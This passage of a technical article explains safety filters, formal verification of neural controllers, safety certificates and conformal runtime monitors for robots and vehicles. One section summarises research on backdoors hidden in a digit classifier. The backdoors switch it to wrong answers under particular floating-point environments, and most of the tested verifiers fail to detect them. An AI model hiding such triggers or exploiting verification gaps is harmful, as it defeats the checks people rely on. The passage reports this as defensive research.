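For many machines, dh/dt changes linearly with the command. The problem is then a quadratic program, a type of optimization that computers solve very quickly.

For the car, h = d − v²/10 works as a barrier function. With α(h) = 10h and a speed of 10 m/s, the condition simplifies to an acceleration of at most 5h − 5. If the obstacle is 11 m away, h is 1 and the car may not accelerate. At 10 m, h is 0 and the car must brake at 5 m/s². With α(h) = 5h, the filter would start correcting the 2 m/s² command at 12.8 m rather than 11.4 m, so the braking would begin earlier and more gently.

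Finding a suitable h is hard. Distance alone would not work for the car, because it can still be positive when a crash is already unavoidable. For h to be a valid barrier function, every state in the safe set must have a command that meets the condition and is within the machine's physical limits. The Hamilton-Jacobi value is a natural choice, but computing it again becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions. Engineers often design h by hand for a particular machine, and the guarantee then depends on their having checked that every safe state has such a command.

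### Barriers that enforce deadlines

A barrier function can also measure how much time a robot has to spare before a deadline. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses this idea to make a robot meet deadlines while it is still learning. The paper expresses the tasks in signal temporal logic, a logic related to LTL for continuous signals and explicit time limits.

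Suppose a robot must reach a moving charger within 60 seconds. The charger is 30 m away and moves at up to 0.5 m/s. The robot can move at 2 m/s, but disturbances may slow it by 0.5 m/s. In the worst case, it must cover 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 m at 1.5 m/s, which takes 40 seconds. The barrier value is therefore 60 − 40 = 20 seconds. While this value is high, the robot can explore freely. As the value approaches zero, the filter steers the robot towards the charger. If there are several tasks, the filter schedules them and uses the task with the least time to spare.

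The robot may be physically unable to satisfy the barrier condition at some step. The optimization therefore includes a heavily penalized slack variable ε that relaxes the condition. The resulting delay is provably at most ε/γ, where γ is the constant in α(b) = γb and b is the time to spare. The theorem does not limit ε, so this bound grows with the amount of slack the filter has to use.

In simulated training, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers every 90 steps, and it did so in 99.56 per cent of cases. It succeeded in 95.2 per cent of cases on a harder task that combined charging with timed visits to two randomly moving targets. Yüksel and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to late arrivals. The robot also earned less reward than an unconstrained one, because it had to keep leaving the area where it earned rewards. The calculation assumes a robot that can immediately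 move in any direction, so a car, which has to turn first, would need a different barrier function.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter keeps an escape plan ready at every step. When the controller proposes a command, the filter searches for a plan that begins with that command, or one close to it, and then brings the machine to a state where it can remain safely. For a car, that state might be a standstill. If the filter finds a plan, it carries out the first step and stores the rest. If it doesn't, it carries out the next step of the stored plan.

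This keeps the machine safe as long as the model is correct. The filter starts with a safe plan, and at each step it either replaces that plan with another safe one or continues to follow it. After the plan's last step, the machine is in a state where it can safely stay. The braking calculation at the start of this section is a simple predictive filter, whose plan is to carry out the command for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a standstill.

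The filter plans only from the current state, so it avoids computing a safe set for every possible state. But it must solve a planning problem at each step, and Weekly and Bayen note that such filters need stricter modelling assumptions. For example, if the wet road allowed braking at only 4 m/s², the car that accelerated at 11.41 m would hit the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s.

The choice of escape plans also affects how permissive a filter is. A filter whose only escape plan is braking has no plan for a car 9 m from the obstacle, even if the car could swerve around it, so it must keep the car out of more situations than necessary.

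Plans must also allow for what the sensors cannot detect. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses obstacles that may be moving behind a corner. Its filter predicts everywhere a hidden obstacle could reach and permits only commands after which a fixed backup manoeuvre avoids all those places. The guarantee covers only the predicted movements, so a faster obstacle could still cause a collision. *SEAMLiS* (2026) applies a similar rule to robots exploring unknown buildings. A robot must see past the edge of the known area before its remaining path becomes shorter than its braking distance. By the same rule, the car in the example should not exceed about 12 m/s if its sensors reach only 15 m.

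### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor normally lets the complex controller operate the machine, but switches to the simple one before the machine reaches a state where the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. In aerospace, engineers often call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance.

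Switching is a blunter response than adjusting a command. The table shows the car's acceleration, in m/s², that would result if its controller commanded +2 m/s² at a speed of 10 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | Smallest change to the command | Switch to full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | +2 | +2 |
| 11 m | 0 | −5 |
| 10.5 m | −2.5 | −5 |
| 10 m | −5 | −5 |

In this design, engineers need to verify only the simple controller, the monitor and the switch. They can retrain or replace the complex controller without repeating that work. But they need to know the states from which the simple controller can recover, and the switch must act in time. At 10 m/s, a vehicle travels 2 m during a 0.2-second delay. The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If it switches back as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly near the boundary,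 so designers usually require some extra margin before the switch back.

A switch is only as good as its backup, and hard braking can itself be dangerous in heavy traffic.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a system of this form, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. The complex controller is the human pilot, who may have lost consciousness or become disoriented. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat organization, two of the design requirements are that the system manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to prevent ground collisions and that it activate only when necessary.

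Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the Auto GCAS software with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Popular Science describes a pilot who lost consciousness over Nevada in January 2020, when the software took over about 2,600 feet up. It saved another unconscious pilot that July.

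These organizations helped to develop the system, and every save depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes is harder to assess, because it describes the system's potential and is not a count of crashes prevented.

The Air Force extended the system to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber reports that it will eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft. Its developers have also built a version that prevents collisions in the air. The system's record is good evidence that a simple automatic override can protect an aircraft from an unverified controller. It doesn't show how often the override would succeed with a learned controller, which might fly close to the limit far more often than a pilot does.

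### Filters that learn from camera images

All four designs need a measurable state and a definition of failure. Both are hard to provide for a household robot that must not spill a bag of sweets. No sensor measures where each sweet is, and no simple equation describes how the bag bends.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict the results of actions. Its encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state, and another part predicts the next latent state for each action. The researchers trained the model on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm and a bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill.

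They then trained a classifier to recognize spills and used reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value. The resulting filter predicts the latent state the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action; otherwise, a learned safety policy takes over. The threshold is above zero to allow for errors and delays.

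The researchers tested the filter on a controller that had learned from demonstrations with the bag sealed, so its training included no spills. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills involved a single sweet. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, probably because the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

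Later filters are more flexible. *AnySafe* (2025) lets users specify a new forbidden outcome with an image while the robot is running. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that needs only an ordinary colour camera and allows for moving obstacles. Several earlier visual filters needed depth sensors or assumed that nothing in the scene moved.

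### Does the guarantee survive learning?

The classical proofs assume a correct model, a correct failure set and an exact value or barrier function. A learned filter may have errors in all of these, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation therefore has no formal assurance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports such an error on a physical robot, whose learned barrier briefly became negative. A valid barrier condition should have prevented this, and only an extra physical margin kept the robot from colliding. Checking a learned barrier separately can sometimes restore the proof.

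Some errors cannot be repaired from within the learned representation. Suppose a robot is heating a pot, but its camera images give no information about temperature. A pot that stays cool and one that gets steadily hotter look the same to the robot. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that a system can have a latent model with no prediction error and still admit no valid safety certificate. In the paper's example, the latent state contains no information about the dangerous quantity, and both that quantity and the danger grow without limit. A monitor that reads only the latent states and commands cannot detect the failure either.

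They also prove that if the hidden part of the state settles down instead of growing, a certificate for the latent state can apply to the real machine with two additional margins. One covers errors in the latent model, and the other covers the largest difference in real safety between physical states that look identical to the filter. A designer can build both margins into the barrier, but must then check that the stricter barrier still satisfies its condition. Measuring the second margin requires access to the true state, which the robot usually lacks.

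A statistical guarantee has weaker requirements. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from examples kept out of training. The filter gives each proposed action a danger score. With 99 known dangerous actions and a permitted error rate of 5 per cent, the designer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of their scores, and the filter blocks any action that scores at or above it. The chance of accepting a new dangerous action is then at most 5 per cent.

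This bound holds even for a poor classifier, but it applies to one action at a time. As with probabilistic shields, the risk accumulates. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 dangerous proposals gets through could reach 64 per cent. The new actions must also come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, and they would not if someone replaced the Skittles with M&M's. The guarantee also assumes a backup policy that can always recover from the states the filter is meant to protect.

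A poor representation also makes the filter more restrictive, because the filter has to block safe actions that it cannot distinguish from dangerous ones. In a visual navigation task, the researchers compared three ways of training the representation at the same error rate. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. However, even this encoder cannot recover information that the camera did not capture.

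Other methods adjust how conservative they are during operation. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures how wrong the world model's recent predictions were, then uses the lowest safety value across a range of possible latent states. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) proves a high-probability guarantee over a limited period for systems that observe only part of their state. Learning-based systems can therefore still have guarantees, but these are usually limits on probability and depend on conditions on the data as well as the model.

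### Filters for robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a control barrier function to such a model without retraining it. The resulting system, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to name the object the robot is most likely to hit, then locates that object with an object detector and depth cameras. It encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the robot's gripper in another. The barrier function measures the gap between the two ellipsoids, and AEGIS makes the smallest change to each movement that keeps them apart.

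The researchers prove that the gripper will never touch the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. In 1,600 simulated episodes without gripper rotation, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent. With rotation, the share rose from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. The filter's calculation added less than half a millisecond per step.

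More than a fifth of the runs had a collision despite the proof. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to the proof's assumptions about perception, which failed when the system chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. In other cases, a part of the arm that the barrier did not cover hit something. For this system, better perception would probably prevent more collisions than a better control theorem.

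With the filter, average task success without rotation also rose from 50.9 to 68.1 per cent, partly because the robot no longer knocked over objects that then got in its way. But on long tasks with rotation, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Avoiding an obstacle can take the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the model may then behave erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the training data covers more of the situations a filter can create.

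## Can a neural controller be proved safe before it is used?

A safety filter corrects commands while the machine is running. If engineers can prove in advance that a neural controller follows a rule, they may not need the filter. A failed proof attempt often reveals where the controller goes wrong. The simplest proofs cover only what the network can output for a given range of inputs. A proof about the whole machine must also track how each output changes the next input.

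### Bounding the output of a small network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set in training, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier receives the network, a range of inputs and a rule for the outputs. It tries either to find an input whose output breaks the rule, called a counterexample, or to prove that none exists.

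Suppose x is a drone's distance from its intended path in metres, somewhere between −1 and 1. A controller with two neurons computes the correction

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

and the drone's next position is x + u. The rule is that the drone must then be within 0.6 m of the path.

The quickest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest values of each quantity. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This bound is correct but too wide to prove the rule. To reach 1.5, the drone would need x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, but at x = 1 the controller outputs −0.5.

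The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the inputs at zero. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and u is −0.5x. Interval arithmetic would still add [0, 1] to [−0.5, 0] and get [−0.5, 1], because it treats x and u as independent. If the verifier keeps x as a symbol, it gets x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies in [0, 0.5]. The same method gives [−0.5, 0] for the negative half, so the two halves together give [−0.5, 0.5], which is the true range and proves the rule.

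Many verifiers also keep the dependence on x without splitting, by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies below 0.5x + 0.5 and above αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Using α = 0 for both neurons bounds the next position within [−1, 1], while α = 1 gives the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5]. The method α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. In larger networks, even the best lines usually give inexact bounds, so verifiers combine them with splitting, a strategy called branch and bound.

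Splitting every neuron into its two cases always gives an exact answer, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

Katz and colleagues introduced an early exact verifier, Reluplex, in 2017. It considered a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

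*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 92 per cent. A deliberately simple tool that searched for counterexamples and then computed linear bounds, without splitting, solved 46 per cent. The competition has also grown, from the 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* to 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks a year later.

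The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters in the largest network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16, image recognition | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, image recognition | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100, image recognition | 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 200 | 62% |

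A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves little to bound. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to approximate with straight lines than ReLU is. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result should be treated with caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so an unsound tool could score well on it. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

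Many of these problems involve checking whether small changes to an image can change its label. Controllers often have only a few inputs, which makes their outputs easier to bound. However, a bound on one output does not prove that the machine stays safe over many steps.

### Following the machine through time

To check the controller and machine together, a verifier starts with the set of possible initial states and bounds the commands the controller could give. It then bounds the states the machine could reach before the next update, and repeats the calculation from there. This produces a reachable set for each moment. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the period covered.

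Each step's bound is computed from the previous one, so any excess width carries over and can grow. In the drone example, the true distance from the path halves at every step. The table shows the bounds at each step.

| Method | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | ±1.5 m | ±57.7 m |
| Splitting at zero, with intervals | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| Splitting and keeping the dependence on x | ±0.5 m | ±0.001 m |

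A real machine also keeps moving between its controller's updates, so the verifier must bound the solutions of the machine's equations of motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks of this kind. Each controller had at most 1,000 neurons, far fewer than the largest networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation.

In one benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. All four tools took less than four seconds to prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. A quadrotor with 12 state variables was harder to verify. CORA proved in 33 seconds that it reaches its target height and stays there, while CROWN-Reach split the initial states into 1,024 parts and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach proved this only after its developers narrowed the ranges of initial states by a factor of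 100.

No tool has solved the full spacecraft docking benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. Simulated runs look safe, but the computed sets of possible states become too wide to prove it. JuliaReach verified an easier version with half the range of initial velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. Frequent control updates also make verification harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second proof must cover 500 actions, and CORA could verify the controller only for a smaller set of initial states.

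The way engineers train a controller can make it much easier to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

The result also depends on the model's assumptions about timing and people. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modelled the same controller as acting continuously and found a violation. In another benchmark, a relative of ACAS Xu gives a pilot new advice every second. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the recommended accelerations, but found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

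From 2025 to 2026, JuliaReach became much faster on several benchmarks, while the other three tools took about as long as before. The set of solved problems hardly changed. All these proofs cover only a fixed period, which is five seconds for the car.

### Certificates that cover the whole future

A certificate can replace the step-by-step calculation with a condition on a single step. A barrier certificate uses a function h like the one in a control barrier filter, but for a controller that is already fixed. It must meet three conditions:

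- h is zero or positive in every initial state.
- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- If h is zero or positive now, it is still zero or positive after the next step.

By induction, the machine never reaches an unsafe state. For the drone, let any distance over 1 m be unsafe and take h = 1 − |x|. The next state is 0.5x, so h becomes 1 − 0.5|x|, which is positive whenever |x| is at most 1. Checking this one step is enough to prove that a drone that starts safe stays safe for a flight of any length.

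A Lyapunov function shows that a machine settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step until the machine arrives. Engineers traditionally derived these functions by hand, but they can also train a neural network to serve as one. Training tests only sampled states, so a separate checker has to confirm that the conditions hold everywhere.

In the drone example, the goal is to bring the drone within 0.05 m of its path, so the function only has to decrease when the drone is farther away than that. The learner tries functions of the form V(x) = |x − c|, which a network with two ReLU neurons can compute.

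The learner starts with samples at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and proposes c = 0.1, for which V falls at all four. The checker then searches all states from −1 to 1 and finds x = 0.1, where V is 0 but rises to 0.05 at the next step. The learner adds this counterexample to its samples and proposes c = 0.03. This time the checker proves that V falls by at least 0.015 at every step outside the strip. V is at most 1.03 at the start and can never be negative, so the drone must reach the strip within 69 steps. It actually needs at most five, but the proof doesn't require simulating any flights.

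The guarantee depends only on the checker, so the learner can use any method, even an unreliable one. The loop may run forever without finding a certificate, but that would not show that the controller is unsafe.

A neural network verifier can check a certificate if engineers combine the controller, the model of motion and the certificate into one network. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve does this for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each certificate has to hold across the whole bounded state space, not just near a few samples. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six.

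Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. No other tool proved any of the 68. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so the proofs cover only that approximation. To extend them to the aircraft, engineers would also need a bound on the approximation error.

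### Certificates and model checking for random environments

When chance affects the next state, a certificate can put an upper bound on the probability of failure. One such certificate is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. It must also be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 in every unsafe state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the certificate's value at the start.

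Suppose the drone on the fifteen-cell map flies east along the bottom row, and V is 1 for a crash, 0.1 at the depot and in the windy cell (2,1), and 0 in the cells beyond the gap. In the windy cell, the expected next value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so V does not rise on average. This proves that the risk of a crash is at most 10 per cent. In larger systems, a neural network can represent V, and the same loop of learner and checker applies. The checker then has to bound the average of V over all possible next states.

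If the environment is an MDP with a manageable number of states, a model checker can calculate the risk exactly. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities. A program builds the chain by running the network on the initial state, adding every state its action could lead to, and repeating this for each new state. The drone's policy reaches only five cells and the crash state. The model checker then solves one equation for each state:

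p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′)

Here p(s) is the probability of eventually crashing from state s, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. The value of p is 1 for a crash and 0 at the customer. The solution for the depot is exactly 0.1.

Engineers run this calculation on the policy they intend to use. In the four-step task where a shield with a limit of 0.1 let an agent take a risk at every step, the calculation would have shown in advance that the total risk was 0.34.

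The number of reachable states limits this method. The network's size hardly matters, because the program only uses the network to look up actions. The method is also harder to apply when each state of the model stands for a range of real positions, because the network may choose different actions within that range. The program then has to bound the network's outputs over the whole range, as in the two-neuron example.

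### When rounding breaks a proof

A sound verifier never declares an unsafe system safe if its assumptions hold. Most verifiers assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round, and the result can depend on the number format. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. The result can also depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs the computer processes at once.

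*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity hid backdoors in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They added neurons that compute sums like the one above and switch the network to wrong answers when the result shows that it is running in a particular computing environment. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

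The researchers tested ten verifier configurations on these networks. All ten reliably detected the easiest of the backdoors based on the order of additions, but none reliably detected the hardest of them or the backdoor based on number format. The hardest backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried, although a possible order of additions would trigger it. They also proved that standard bounding methods can produce bounds that exclude a deployed network's output even when those bounds contain the exact output.

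These backdoors require someone to tamper with the network's weights. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter mainly when a property barely holds. A buyer with an untrusted supplier has more reason to worry, because a proof that ignores rounding would not rule out a backdoor.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they expect a practical one to need strong assumptions about the deployed system. If the computer always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and the computer's rounding rules. Both papers also suggest using networks with simpler number formats, which either avoid floating-point errors or keep them within known limits.

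VNN-COMP changed its rules for related reasons. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the constraints, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the constraints exactly. If its output misses them by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

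Ordinary bugs are a more common problem. The 2026 competition recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, and its developer says a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that another program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

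### Shielding only where the proof fails

A controller proved safe for most inputs is still not safe to use alone, but the proof shows which inputs need a shield. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use this information in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to reduce the time a system spends running its shield.

The researchers trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and examined the best five for each. In Particle World, an agent moves around a flat area with obstacles. None of the five agents for this task collided in 100 random trials, but verification found that each would choose an unsafe action for some inputs.

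In tests, a shield that checked every action prevented all collisions, but the agents needed 31 to 40 times as much computing time with the shield as without it, although it changed only 5 to 11 per cent of their actions. The shield has to evaluate logical formulas about continuous quantities at each step, which takes longer than looking up an action in a table.

Verification-guided shielding reduces the number of checks:

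1. A sampling method divides the possible inputs into regions that are probably safe and regions that may not be.
2. A verifier, Marabou, checks each probably safe region. If it finds a counterexample, the region joins the unsafe set.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones.
4. An optional step turns these regions into a shorter logical formula.
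5. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in one of the unsafe regions.

The clusters may include some safe inputs, but they include every unsafe region. Merging can therefore make the shield run more often than necessary without weakening the guarantee. The table gives the range of results across the five agents for each task.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
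|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with the shield running | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Computing time with the shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computing time with guided shielding | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

The computing times are relative to running the agent without a shield. The method cut computing time by 41 to 65 per cent in Particle World, but even there the agents were still at least 13 times slower than without a shield. The optional fourth step made the system slightly slower, so the researchers left it out of these tests.

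In Mapless Navigation, a robot navigates using only local sensors. The researchers skipped the formal check in step 2 for this task to save time, so the regions without a shield are only probably safe. This task has the largest savings in the table, up to 71 per cent, but they are not backed by a full proof of safety.

For Particle World, formal verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a 160-processor cluster. Corsi and colleagues consider this time reasonable because verification happens only once, before deployment. If engineers retrain the agent, they have to map its safe regions again but can keep the shield.

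## How can a monitor warn before a violation happens?

When engineers can neither prove a controller safe nor compute a shield for it, they can still monitor it. A monitor that reads only the trace so far can report a violation, such as a drone hitting a wall, only after it happens. A predictive monitor can warn before a violation because it also estimates what will happen next. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a predictive monitor as a program that calculates the probability of a bad pattern within the next k steps.

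With an exact model, a monitor can predict the system's future behavior by logical deduction. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes a monitor for a rover that, according to its model, aborts its mission after detecting dangerous radiation. The monitor reported two events in advance that the rover would not complete the mission. When the rover deviated from the model, the monitor detected this but gave no advance warning.

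Learning systems rarely come with such a model, so their monitors usually predict the next states with a neural network trained on past runs. Because those predictions can be wrong, the monitor also needs a bound on their error.

### Measuring the distance to a violation

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Yüksel and colleagues used to write their robot's deadlines, can give a margin by which a rule is met or broken, instead of just "true" or "false". For the rule "always stay at least 2 m away", the margin at each step is the distance minus 2 m. Distances of 5, 3 and 2.5 m give margins of 3, 1 and 0.5 m. The "always" operator takes the smallest margin, so the margin for the whole run is 0.5 m. A negative margin would mean the robot had broken the rule.

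"Eventually" takes the largest margin instead. If the robot must also come within 4 m at some step to read a label, the same distances give margins of −1, 1 and 1.5, so the rule's margin is 1.5. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, so the two rules together have a margin of 0.5. "Or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

Margins are useful for prediction because they show how large measurement errors can be without changing the verdict. With a margin of 0.5 m, the robot has kept the rule even if every measured distance is wrong by up to 0.5 m.

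### Turning past errors into a bound

Suppose a network predicts that the robot will be 2.4 m and then 2.9 m from the obstacle over the next two steps. The predicted margin is 0.4. Whether that is enough depends on how wrong the network tends to be, which a statistical method called conformal prediction can estimate from past runs. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to margins as follows:

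1. Collect k runs that played no part in training the network. For each, subtract the actual margin from the predicted one. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
2. Choose a permitted error rate δ, sort the errors from lowest to highest, and take the one at position ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Subtract this error from the predicted margin of the new run. If the result is positive, the monitor clears the run. Otherwise it warns.

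For example, 19 calibration runs might give these errors in metres:

−0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6

With δ = 0.05, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the bound is the largest error, 0.6. Subtracting this bound from the robot's predicted margin of 0.4 gives −0.2, so the monitor warns. If the predicted margin were 0.8, the result would be 0.2, and the monitor would clear the run.

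The method works because the new run is drawn from the same source as the other 19. Its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it exceeds all the others at most one time in 20. This guarantee holds for any kind of network, though a poor one makes the bound larger. With only 18 runs, the formula requires a nineteenth error, which does not exist, so no finite bound is possible at 95 per cent.

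Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and set δ to 0.05. The error was within the bound in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor cleared was safe. They also tested two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs each. The error was within the bound in 92 to 98 of 100 runs, depending on the controller and the rule, and the monitor wrongly cleared at most two runs in each set of 100.

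They also tried bounding the predicted state at every future step. This shows which part of a rule is at risk, but it divides δ among the steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, that requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, and the warnings were more conservative.

### What the 95 per cent covers

The 95 per cent coverage is an average over repeated draws of the calibration runs and the new run, all from the same distribution, so a particular calibration set may give lower coverage. With 19 calibration runs, about one set in seven (0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135) gives a bound that covers fewer than 90 per cent of new runs. Coverage varies less with larger calibration sets.

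Even if a monitor's bound holds with 95% probability over all runs, the runs it clears can be unsafe more than 5% of the time. In 1,000 runs, the bound may fail on about 50. If the monitor clears only 200 runs, all 50 failures could be among them, so a quarter of the cleared runs could be unsafe.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can miss a large share of violations without breaking its guarantee. The paper's monitors estimate current margins from overhead images of real Waymo driving data, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. One rule held at 96 per cent of time steps. A monitor certified 85 per cent of all steps as safe, and 98.5 per cent of these certifications were correct. But it also certified 31.9 per cent of the steps that broke the rule. This didn't violate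 the guarantee because such steps were rare.

That guarantee applied to one randomly chosen moment in each run. A stricter version uses the largest error in each calibration run, so that the bound covers all moments of a new run together. In the tests, this version produced no wrong certifications, but it certified only 52 per cent of steps for the same rule. The same choice between covering one moment and covering the whole run applies to a predictive monitor that makes a new prediction at every step, because each prediction adds another chance of error.

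### When conditions change

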